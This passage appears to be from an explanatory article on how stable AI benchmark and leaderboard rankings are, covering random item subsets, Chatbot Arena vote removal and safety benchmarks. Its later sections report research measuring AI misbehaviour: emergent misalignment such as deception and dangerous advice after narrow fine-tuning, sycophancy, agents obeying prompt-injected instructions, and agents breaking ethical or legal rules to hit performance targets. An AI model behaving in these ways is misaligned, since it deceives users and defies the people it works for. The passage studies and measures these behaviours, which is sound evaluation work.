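It also can't explain why some rankings were reversed. Models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge ranked near the bottom on text-completion items about the same religion. The researchers attribute such reversals to changes in format or scoring, and to benchmarks that define the same skill differently.

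### Why a few random subsets give very inaccurate scores

A random subset can reproduce the ranking well and still give the wrong scores. Ling and colleagues studied this on 70 benchmarks covering text, images and tasks for AI agents, with 10,000 random draws at each of six subset sizes. For each draw, they calculated the absolute difference between each model's scores on the subset and the full set, then averaged over the models. Most draws had a small average error, but a few had a much larger one.

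Their explanation starts from the fact, noted earlier, that a random subset tends to be easier or harder for all the models at once. Each model's error therefore has two parts:

error = common shift + the model's own deviation

The common shift is the average error over all the models, with its sign. To calculate its size, Ling and colleagues assume that every model's error has the same variance and that the errors of any two models have the same correlation, written q here. For m models, the standard deviation of the common shift is

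s = cσ√(q + (1 − q)/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores on single items and c is the factor given earlier for subsamples, √((n − k)/(k(n − 1))).

The average error is always at least as large as the common shift. Testing more models reduces (1 − q)/m but not q, so the risk of a very inaccurate subset remains however many models are tested. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to similar designs, overlapping training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

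In most draws, the shift is small and the error comes mainly from the models' own deviations. With many models, the most common average error is therefore close to cσ√(1 − q) × √(2/π). A higher q lowers this value and raises s, so typical draws become more accurate while bad draws become worse, which gives the distribution its long tail.

The common shift leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the models' own deviations matter for the order. The error in the gap between two models has a standard deviation of

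cσ√(2(1 − q))

which falls as q rises. Similar behaviour among the models therefore makes their scores less predictable and their ranking more stable.

With random subsets of 10 percent of TruthfulQA's original 817 questions, the average error was 3.52 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.52 across draws. Under this model, those figures imply that cσ is about 4.4 points and q is about 0.57. The table shows what would happen at other values of q.

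| q | Typical common shift | Chance of a shift above 6 points | Typical error in the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 points | almost zero | 6.2 points |
| 0.3 | 2.6 points | 2% | 5.2 points |
| 0.57 (TruthfulQA) | 3.4 points | 8% | 4.1 points |
| 0.8 | 4.0 points | 13% | 2.8 points |

Ling and colleagues designed BestRand to reduce the common shift. The method draws a pool of items four times as large as the planned subset and runs five "probe" models on the pool. It then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' scores best match their scores on the whole pool.

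On TruthfulQA, with 10 percent of the questions, BestRand lowers the average error from 3.52 to 2.60 points and halves its standard deviation, but the mean ρ rises only from 0.959 to 0.961. Across the 44 text benchmarks, with 20 percent of the items, the average error falls from 2.11 to 1.73 points and ρ rises from 0.941 to 0.942. The error model predicts this, because BestRand mostly removes a shift that never affected the ranking. BestRand is useful for estimating the scores themselves, but a plain random subset ranks the models almost as well.

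### Random subsets compared with carefully chosen ones

Other methods choose items based on how earlier models answered them. The anchor points method groups items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together. It keeps the most central item of each group and weights it by the group's size. The tinyBenchmarks method uses item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It also picks representative items from groups, then uses a new model's answers to predict how that model would do on the rest.

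A method like this is worth using only if it does better than a random subset of the same size. Ling and colleagues compared the two on TruthfulQA with 20 models that were not used to choose the items. The figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated runs.

| Method | ρ with 5% kept | ρ with 20% kept | Mean ρ over five shares, 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.930 ± 0.036 | 0.977 ± 0.012 | 0.966 |
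| tinyBenchmarks | 0.896 ± 0.075 | 0.970 ± 0.009 | 0.946 |
| Anchor points | 0.884 ± 0.010 | 0.974 ± 0.006 | 0.942 |

With 10 percent of the questions kept, random subsets averaged 0.959 and tinyBenchmarks averaged 0.925. The random subsets' results correspond to a model typically moving 2.2 places in the ranking with 5 percent of the questions, 1.7 places with 10 percent and 1.2 places with 20 percent.

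The differences on TruthfulQA alone are uncertain because the two selection methods had only three runs each, compared with 10,000 for the random subsets. But the averages over all 44 text benchmarks differ in the same direction: 0.921 for random subsets, 0.904 for tinyBenchmarks and 0.802 for anchor points.

The selection methods in this comparison used the answers of only five models. When items are marked right or wrong, five models can produce only 32 different patterns of answers to an item, too few to group hundreds of items precisely. Ling and colleagues found that such methods estimate scores more accurately with records from hundreds or thousands of models, so someone who has those records may have reason to prefer selection methods to random subsets.

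Items chosen to reproduce the full set's results also reproduce its faults. Namjoo and colleagues ran their wording classifier on the TruthfulQA items that tinyBenchmarks had selected, after excluding one duplicate and four outdated items. The classifier's AUC was 0.702, compared with 0.700 for random sets of 100 pairs.

### How much the results vary between benchmarks

In random subsets of every size, the model ranking is much less stable on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on TruthfulQA. GPQA has 546 items in this study and, like TruthfulQA, 20 test models. The reliabilities in the table are calculated from each mean ρ with the formula given earlier.

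| Share kept | TruthfulQA: mean ρ | TruthfulQA: reliability | GPQA: mean ρ | GPQA: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.930 | 0.99 | 0.430 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.959 | 0.99 | 0.573 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.977 | 0.99 | 0.717 | 0.79 |

For each benchmark, the three sizes give the same reliability, which suggests that the formula works well. GPQA's smaller size explains only part of the difference in ρ, since a 10 percent subset of GPQA has more items than a 5 percent subset of TruthfulQA. The rest depends on how far apart the models are and how similarly they behave.

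Individual draws also vary far more on GPQA than on TruthfulQA. With 5 percent of items kept, ρ had a standard deviation of 0.21 on GPQA, so a draw one standard deviation below the mean would have a ρ of 0.22, compared with 0.89 on TruthfulQA. The most variable results come from small panels of test models. RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs, had only seven test models, and at 5 percent its mean ρ was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

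### Why the two TruthfulQA studies give different results

In Ling and colleagues' study, random subsets of only about 82 questions were enough to reach a ρ of 0.959. In *Judging by the Cover*, random subsets of 476 pairs reached nearly the same value, 0.961. Both studies used TruthfulQA, but Ling and colleagues ranked 20 models by the truthfulness of their responses to 817 questions, while *Judging by the Cover* ranked 14 models by which answer they chose in each of 790 pairs.

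The reliability of the ranking is about 0.99 in the first study and roughly 0.9 in the second. Wider gaps between the models in the first study would produce this difference even if the questions were equally good, and the change in format may also contribute.

With a reliability of 0.99, a random subset containing 60 percent of the items should have a ρ of about 0.99. A ρ of 0.915 for a cleaned set would then be a clear sign that the cleaning had changed the ranking. But for the 14 models that Namjoo and colleagues ranked, 0.915 is within the range of random subsets. The random subsets used as a yardstick therefore have to be evaluated with the same models and scoring method as the cleaned set.

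## Chatbot Arena and other leaderboards: a stable order with an uncertain winner

Many people consult a leaderboard to find the best model. Spearman's correlation (ρ) over the whole list is a poor guide to that, because it gives the top places no extra weight. In February 2026 the leaderboard of SWE-Bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, ranked 173 systems. Shuffling the first 13 at random and leaving the rest in place would still give an average ρ of 0.9996 with the original ranking.

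Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found in *SOTA or Luck?* that the order of those 13 systems is unsettled. They used the m-out-of-n bootstrap described earlier, drawing 268 tasks with replacement 5,000 times, which disturbs the scores about as much as keeping a random 35 percent of the tasks. On the full benchmark, two systems tied for first place, each solving 79.2 percent of the tasks. One came first in 30.5 percent of the draws, the other in 29.0 percent, and the third-placed system in 26.4 percent. They also gave each system a rank interval, a range of places that covers at least 80 percent of its draws. Both leaders' intervals run from 1 to 6, and the 13 systems form a group because all their intervals include sixth place. With 95 percent intervals, the group grows to 24.

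### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. Each vote is an item, but unlike a benchmark question it involves only two models.

Arena combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each model i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

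P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong model raises a score more than a win over a weak one. It counts each win or loss twice and treats a tie as one win and one loss. It then converts the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

The leads at the top are far smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 for the week to November 22, 2026. With a 7-point lead, users can be expected to prefer Carbon in 51 percent of direct comparisons. Seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another. A week earlier, the top two had 1526 and 1522 points, which IT之家 counted as a tie.

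### Finding the votes that decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove from Chatbot Arena to change the leader. They used a public set of 57,477 votes from the site. These votes form 1.65 billion pairs alone, which makes trying every combination impossible, so they used an approximation.

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and pair the leader with the rival closest to it.
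2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between these two models would change without it. A formula gives the estimate directly, so there is no need to fit the scores again for every vote.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the rival has overtaken the leader. If it hasn't, try the next closest rival.

On a set of about 50,000 votes this takes less than three minutes on a laptop. Because of the last step, every reversal the method finds is real. It can still miss some, for instance when several votes matter only in combination.

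Removing two votes was enough. The top two models were versions of GPT-4, and one of them had lost both votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect. If the fitted scores give a model a 95 percent chance of winning and it loses, it falls 0.95 wins short of expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. Removing an upset therefore raises the loser's score nearly twice as much. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led originally, but removing a defeat raises the model that suffered it, so the loser of the two votes must have been second.)

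Huang and colleagues ran the same search on other voting sites and on basketball results. They also removed a random 1 percent of the votes from each dataset, and did this 100 times.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share | Leader stays first, random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100% |
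| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100% |

MT-Bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers and the 80 questions were designed to separate the models. The size of the lead also matters. When they deleted all the votes on Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of 2. MT-Bench has only six models, so a close rival for first place is less likely.

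Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own, so several models can share first place. Even under this ranking, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models were in first place.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used the same votes to measure how removals affect the whole ranking as well as the leader. Their search needed five removals to change the leader, though neither method is certain to find the smallest set. They then removed 30 votes chosen to disturb the order of all 64 models as much as possible. Kendall's correlation with the original ranking was still about 0.994, so only about six of the 2,016 pairs of models had reversed. Removing 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

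Whole-list correlations can also hide larger changes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every vote on the most influential model, 28 models changed rank, one of them by 10 places, and five of the top ten positions changed, but Kendall's correlation fell by only 0.03.

### Worst-case removal and random removal

Huang and colleagues look for the most damaging removal, while the usual test measures the effect of a typical one. If 1 percent of the votes are removed at random, both decisive votes will be among them about once in 10,000 draws, along with about 570 others. If the two GPT-4 versions took part in 5,000 votes between them, the draw would remove about 50 of those, some of which helped the leader and some of which hurt it. The chance of removing only the two decisive votes from those 5,000 is less than 1 in 10²⁵.

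Yet the leader changed in 23 of the 100 random draws, because the lead was so small that the net effect of about 50 chance removals often exceeded it. Removing the two upsets was the quickest way to reverse the order, but many other combinations would also have done it.

The random draws also give an estimate of the lead. Removing a share f of the votes at random changes the gap between two models by about √(f/(1 − f)) standard errors. With 1 percent removed, that is 0.10 standard errors, so a leader that stays first in 77 percent of draws must be about 0.07 standard errors ahead. A lead of that size should survive 99 percent of draws that remove 0.1 percent of the votes, and Huang and colleagues found 97 percent. The next table shows how often a leader should stay first, for leads of different sizes, when there is only one serious rival.

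| Lead, in standard errors | 1% removed | 10% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 76% | 58% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 77% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

With half the votes removed, the leader on Chatbot Arena would have kept first place in only about half of random draws. Random removal can detect an uncertain winner if it removes enough votes. The 100 percent results for the other sites are weak evidence of a secure leader, because a lead of a quarter of a standard error would survive all 100 draws about half the time when each draw removes 1 percent of the data.

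Random removal tests whether another crowd of similar voters would choose the same leader, while worst-case removal tests whether the result depends on a few votes, which could be mistakes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, on the two decisive votes: "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". Worst-case removal also doesn't assume that the votes are independent, and they may not be when the same people vote many times.

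A small percentage in these results does not always mean a weak lead, though. The conference slides for Huang, Shen and colleagues' *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1 percent of the data overturns it. Suppose one model beats another by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The lead is two standard errors, and cancelling it takes 200 removals, or 2 percent of the votes. A result of 501,000 to 499,000 is also a lead of two standard errors, but cancelling it takes only 0.2 percent. Under the rule, only the second result is questionable, although the statistical evidence for both is equally strong. Part of MT-Bench's advantage in the table comes from its small number of votes. Chatbot Arena's result is worrying mainly because the absolute number of removals, two, is so small.

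### How often the reported winner is really the best

*SOTA or Luck?* measures how often the leading model stays in first place. *The Leaderboard Lottery* estimates how often the model in first place is truly the best, which requires simulated data with a known true order. The simulations imitate six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking of openly available models. When the prompts were redrawn, the reported winner was the true best between 0 and 58 percent of the time, depending on the data. A simulated version of Chatbot Arena had the same problem.

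A separate confidence interval for each model does not resolve the uncertainty about the winner, because the leader is picked from many noisy results, and the more models there are, the more likely it is that one scores high by luck. The proposed remedy is to report a set of plausible winners, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. A bootstrap version works roughly as follows.

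1. Draw a bootstrap sample of prompts, the same for all models, and calculate the difference in score between every two models.
2. Measure how far each difference has moved from its value on the full data, in standard errors, and note the largest movement.
3. Repeat many times, and find the threshold that the largest movement exceeds in only 5 percent of the samples.
4. Go back to the full data, and exclude every model that some rival beats by more than the threshold.

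The threshold accounts for all the comparisons at once, so the remaining set should contain the true best model at least 95 percent of the time. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that the sets reached this level but contained between 8 and 35 models. The method requires only each model's score on each prompt, which a benchmark maker already has.

The range of 0 to 58 percent makes leaderboards look worse than they are for some purposes. A winner a tenth of a point below the true best counts as a failure, just like one ten points below. If 20 models are almost equal, the true best will come first only about 5 percent of the time, but the user still gets a model nearly as good as any other.

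The winner also depends on what "best" means. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025), which looks for the smallest set of algorithms likely to contain the winner, distinguishes the algorithm with the highest average accuracy from the one most likely to come first on a future dataset. If model A wins narrowly on six of ten datasets and model B wins by a wide margin on the other four, B has the higher average, but A is more likely to win on the next dataset.

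Selecting the top score also inflates it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten equally good models each have an independent error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by comparing the winner's score in each bootstrap sample with the same model's score on the full set, then scaling the difference to the full number of tasks. Their estimate for SWE-Bench Verified is 0.9 points, and correcting for it would lower the leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 percent.

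The correction was tested on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on one half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The inflation in the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

### The same problem when choosing a prompt

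Researchers also rank prompts, the instructions they give a model before a task, and usually keep only the best one. For *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and 20 for MMLU. They tested the prompts on three small models, drawing five random subsets of the questions at each subset size and using the same subsets for all 20 prompts. The table gives the results for GSM8K.

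| Model | Questions | Mean ρ between two subsets | Two subsets pick the same best prompt | Subsets that pick the most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 50 | 0.67 | 30% | 60% |
| Phi | 50 | 0.76 | 10% | 40% |
| Qwen | 50 | 0.46 | 10% | 40% |
| Mistral | 200 | 0.88 | 20% | 40% |
| Phi | 200 | 0.91 | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen | 200 | 0.67 | 30% | 60% |

Du and colleagues use the last column to report about 40 percent agreement on the best prompt with 50 questions. That column overstates agreement, because it would show 20 percent even if all five subsets chose different winners. The fourth column is easier to interpret. With 200 questions, the rankings of Phi's prompts had an average ρ of 0.91, but two subsets chose the same best prompt only one time in five.

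The clearly bad prompts keep ρ high, as weak models do in a panel, while several good prompts are nearly equal. The percentages are rough because there are only five subsets per size. For Mistral, agreement between two subsets rose from 30 to 60 percent when the number of questions increased from 50 to 100, then fell to 20 percent with 200.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus one standard error, which penalises prompts with erratic results. Their largest improvement was with Qwen and 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy on a subset not used for the choice rose from 22.8 to 31.2 percent. But the accuracy varied by about 13 points from one subset to the next, and on MMLU the rule sometimes chose a worse prompt than the plain average did. This precaution takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is limited.

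### Measures for the top of the ranking

First-place retention, the share of random subsets in which the top model stays first, is the simplest alternative to ρ, provided the test removes enough items. On KINA, retention was 94 percent with half the questions kept. By the calculation used for Chatbot Arena, that corresponds to a lead of about 1.6 standard errors over a single rival.

A paired difference shows how strong the evidence is for one model over another. On SWE-Bench Verified, the leaders each solved 396 tasks and the fourth-placed system solved 387. Suppose one leader and this system had different results on 61 tasks, with the leader solving 35 of them and the other system solving 26. The difference would be 1.8 percentage points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be chance. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give a standard error of 2.6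 points, which is too large because it ignores the tasks on which both systems succeeded or both failed.

Rank intervals extend this to all the models. In the pairwise method described earlier, Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's procedure, which makes the tests stricter to account for how many there are. They point out that the guarantee holds only for a model chosen before the ranking. An interval for whichever model came first therefore needs a stricter method that covers all the models at once. The alternative is to report a set of plausible winners.

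The intervals in *SOTA or Luck?* come from a bootstrap instead. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers groups of exactly tied models as the benchmark grows very large and the share of tasks in each draw shrinks toward zero. With 268 draws from 500 tasks, this holds only approximately. They acknowledge that the score correction can be too large or too small when the real gaps are about the size of the noise. Their groups are best read as a rough indication of which models the benchmark cannot separate.

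Another approach keeps a single correlation but gives more weight to the top. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) warns that measures that treat all places alike can miss differences that matter. One option, described in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), is to replace the ranks with Savage scores before calculating the correlation. For m models, the Savage score of place i is

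1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m

The gap between first and second place is then 1, and the gap between ninth and tenth is 1/9. With ten models, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.86 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.998. Spearman's correlation is 0.988 in both cases.

The weighting only partly solves the problem. In a panel of 64 models, swapping the top two still gives a high Savage correlation of 0.98. The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses weights that shrink exponentially, and a setting determines how many places count appreciably. Two papers with different settings would report different values for the same pair of rankings. Retention and the set of plausible winners are easier to interpret for a claim about first place.

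### When the broad order is enough

Many users don't need to know which model is best. For everyday work, they may only want to avoid weak models, and a high ρ is good evidence that a leaderboard can separate those from strong ones. If tens of thousands of votes aren't enough to tell the top two models apart, the average voter would lose little by using the second. When the lead is as small as Gemini 4 Carbon's, price or speed is a better reason than rank to choose between the top two.

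This reply does not help a developer that advertises first place or a researcher who claims a new record, because both claims are about the winner. The top score on SWE-Bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflates the current leaders' scores by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that.

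## Safety benchmarks: agreement within one benchmark and disagreement between several

Most safety benchmarks need a person or an AI model to decide whether each response is harmful. The benchmark's makers choose this judge, write its instructions, set a scoring rule and define harm. Removing items at random changes none of these choices, just as random subsets of TruthfulQA kept its faulty items. A ranking can therefore pass the removal test and still change if a different judge is used.

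Model rankings from a single benchmark often agree closely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* studied six safety benchmarks and found that selected subsets could reproduce the full-set ranking at a ρ above 0.90. Where the method reached that level, it needed at most a fifth of the items. Researchers who changed the judge, the test settings or the benchmark itself found much less agreement.

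### Removing one of 13 datasets from an emergent-misalignment benchmark

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, present EMERGE, a benchmark that ranks models by how susceptible they are to this. They fine-tuned (trained further) eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they calculate

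shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaves on 20 percent of items before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards has a shift of 0.5. A model's susceptibility is its average shift over the behaviours and datasets.

Each dataset gives its own ranking of the eight models, and Domingues and colleagues compared these rankings in two ways. The last column gives the average ρ expected if all eight models were equally susceptible.

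| Rankings compared | Datasets in both rankings | ρ | Equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 datasets and all 13 | 12 | 0.905 or higher | 0.91 |
| One dataset and another | None | 0.80 on average, 0.33 at worst | 0 |

The figures are compatible because an average over 13 datasets hides the differences between them. Removing one dataset changes a model's average by a twelfth of the difference between the model's result on that dataset and its average over all 13. If a model's shift on one dataset is 0.12 above its average, removing that dataset lowers the average by 0.01. That could reverse the order of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, which score 0.220 and 0.217, but not that of the top two models, which score 0.565 and 0.306.

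The mean correlation of 0.80 between single datasets is stronger evidence for the ranking than the minimum of 0.905, because the rankings it compares have no datasets in common. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it implies a reliability of about 0.98 for the average of 13 datasets. The minimum of 0.905 is close to the average value we would expect if the models were equal. The lowest of 13 such values would usually be below that average, so 0.905 does reflect real differences between the models, but it is much weaker evidence than it appears.

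The correlation of 0.33 is between a dataset of wrong mathematics and one of bad medical advice, and it is the lowest of 78 pairs. With only eight models, about one pair in 20 would fall that low by chance even if the true correlation were 0.80 for every pair.

### Why a stable rank can still be misleading

EMERGE's ranking also stays nearly the same when its scoring changes. Its two AI judges put the eight models in the same order. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds for counting a response as coherent and as misaligned, and ρ never fell below 0.976, the value when two adjacent models swap places. Only models with close scores changed places, as in Safety-Flag's calibration ranking.

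Agreement between judges doesn't show that either is right. On single responses, the two judges agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Their agreement with a human annotator averaged only about 0.60, and it was 0.30 on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The comparison is rough because there was only one annotator and the labelled responses included extra difficult cases. Still, the judges may share some errors, which would not appear as disagreement between them.

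There is good evidence that EMERGE detects harmful training. For most datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after harmless training.

The ranking of the least susceptible models is harder to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B was the least susceptible, with an average shift of 0.001, and stayed last at every threshold. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had little effect on this model because it did not change an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers.

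One of the paper's datasets trains models to state falsehoods, and a model that learned to do so should also state them on subjects outside the training data. The shift on questions about such subjects was 0.995 for Ministral-3-14B, but 0.010 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two models ranked as least susceptible. This check used only 23 questions, and Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive on other tests. But Qwen3.8-27B may rank last because it barely learned the harmful task, rather than because it learned the task without becoming more broadly misaligned. Removing test items or datasets can't distinguish these explanations, since the model would come last either way.

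### Rewording the judge's instructions on HarmBench

HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests. A judge model decides whether each response is harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions and applied them to the same responses from six models. Half had the judge assess each claim separately, and half had it give one overall verdict. Half also gave the judge an expert role. All 12 used the same definition of harm and the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models ranked.

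The instructions changed the scores a great deal. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses counted as harmful was 13.3 percent with one version of the instructions and 37.5 percent with another. Most of the variation came from wording alone. Among versions with the same structure and role, DeepSeek's rate still varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

The rankings changed less, with a mean Kendall's τ of 0.89 between versions. Six models make 15 pairs, so two versions ordered slightly less than one pair differently on average. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests with replacement 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 versions ordered a pair differently.

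| Pair of models | Redraws with a disagreement |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 and any other model | 1% or less |

These percentages are high partly because a single version with a different order is enough to count as a reversal. Most of the reversals involved models in the middle of the ranking. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest harmful rate, or tied for it, under all 12. But MiniMax M2's lead over GPT-4.1 was small, and the order of those two was uncertain.

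Random removal would not reveal some of these reversals. With one version, 26.6 percent of GLM-5's responses and 19.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were harmful. Removing a fifth of the requests at random would change that 7.2-point gap by about 1.5 points, so GLM-5 would rank as less safe in nearly every draw. With another version, the rates were 15.0 percent for GLM-5 and 16.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked as less safe.

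Much of the change in scores comes from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The share of responses to these requests counted as harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. A quarter of HarmBench's requests are about copyright, so this variation alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. A random subset keeps roughly the same proportion of copyright requests, but removing the whole category would show how much the ranking depends on it.

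Using different judge models as well lowered the mean τ to 0.74. Different judges received different instructions in that experiment, so it can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the instructions. Neither experiment compared the verdicts with human labels, so Zhang concludes that the benchmark is under-specified, not that any particular version is wrong.

### Changing the test settings

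The settings used to run the models can also change the ranking. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested three small open-weight models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt's wording, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the model's answers and the scoring method. To score a model, they either used its written answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

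For TruthfulQA, they also drew three subsets, each with 80 percent of the items, and ranked the models on each subset under four settings.

| Prompt | Scoring method | Order on all three subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Written answer | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Minimal | Answer probabilities | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed | Written answer | Qwen, Yi, Mistral |
| Detailed | Answer probabilities | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

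Changing the items never changed the order of the three models, apart from one exact tie between Qwen and Yi, but each model ranked first under at least one of the settings. A removal test under any one setting would have given a ρ at or near 1, which a user could have taken as strong evidence for whichever model led under that setting.

The next table covers all the settings. Three models can appear in six orders. The last column shows, for the pair of models whose order was least consistent across settings, the share of settings in which the less frequent winner ranked higher. The highest possible value is 50 percent.

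| Benchmark | Settings | Orders that occurred | Less frequent winner ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 48 | 4 of 6 | 44% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 48 | 5 of 6 | 35% |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 48 | 6 of 6 | 29% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 12 | 3 of 6 | 25% |

Part of the instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the 48 percent falls to 36 percent with written answers alone and to zero with answer probabilities alone. The settings were also hand-picked, and some are less common than others. With only the more standard settings, XSTest still produced five of the six possible orders. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so the results may not apply to leading models.

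*Safety Under Scaffolding* found similar effects in six leading models. Letting models answer freely instead of choosing from a list raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The study scored the two formats differently, so these gaps reflect the scoring methods as well as the models' behaviour.

The same setting can also raise one model's score and lower another's. When software split each sycophancy question into smaller tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's safety score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, a relative shift of 35.6 points.

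### Four agent-safety benchmarks with no common order

AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks, which makes new kinds of harm possible. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The table gives the unsafe rates of six of the models.

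| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical. For the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks, W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. For k rankings without ties, W converts to an average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings:

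mean ρ = (kW − 1)/(k − 1)

With k = 4 and W = 0.10, the mean ρ is −0.20. Four random orders would give, on average, a W of 0.25 and a mean ρ of zero, so there is no evidence of a common order.

Some of the disagreement comes from benchmarks that barely separate the models. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models had an unsafe rate of zero, and Grok 4.20's 2 percent was a single case out of 50. InjecAgent's ranking of these models therefore depends on that case, which a random half of the items would omit half the time. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 models scored between 4 and 20 percent on 50 tasks, so many adjacent models in the ranking differ by only one or two tasks.

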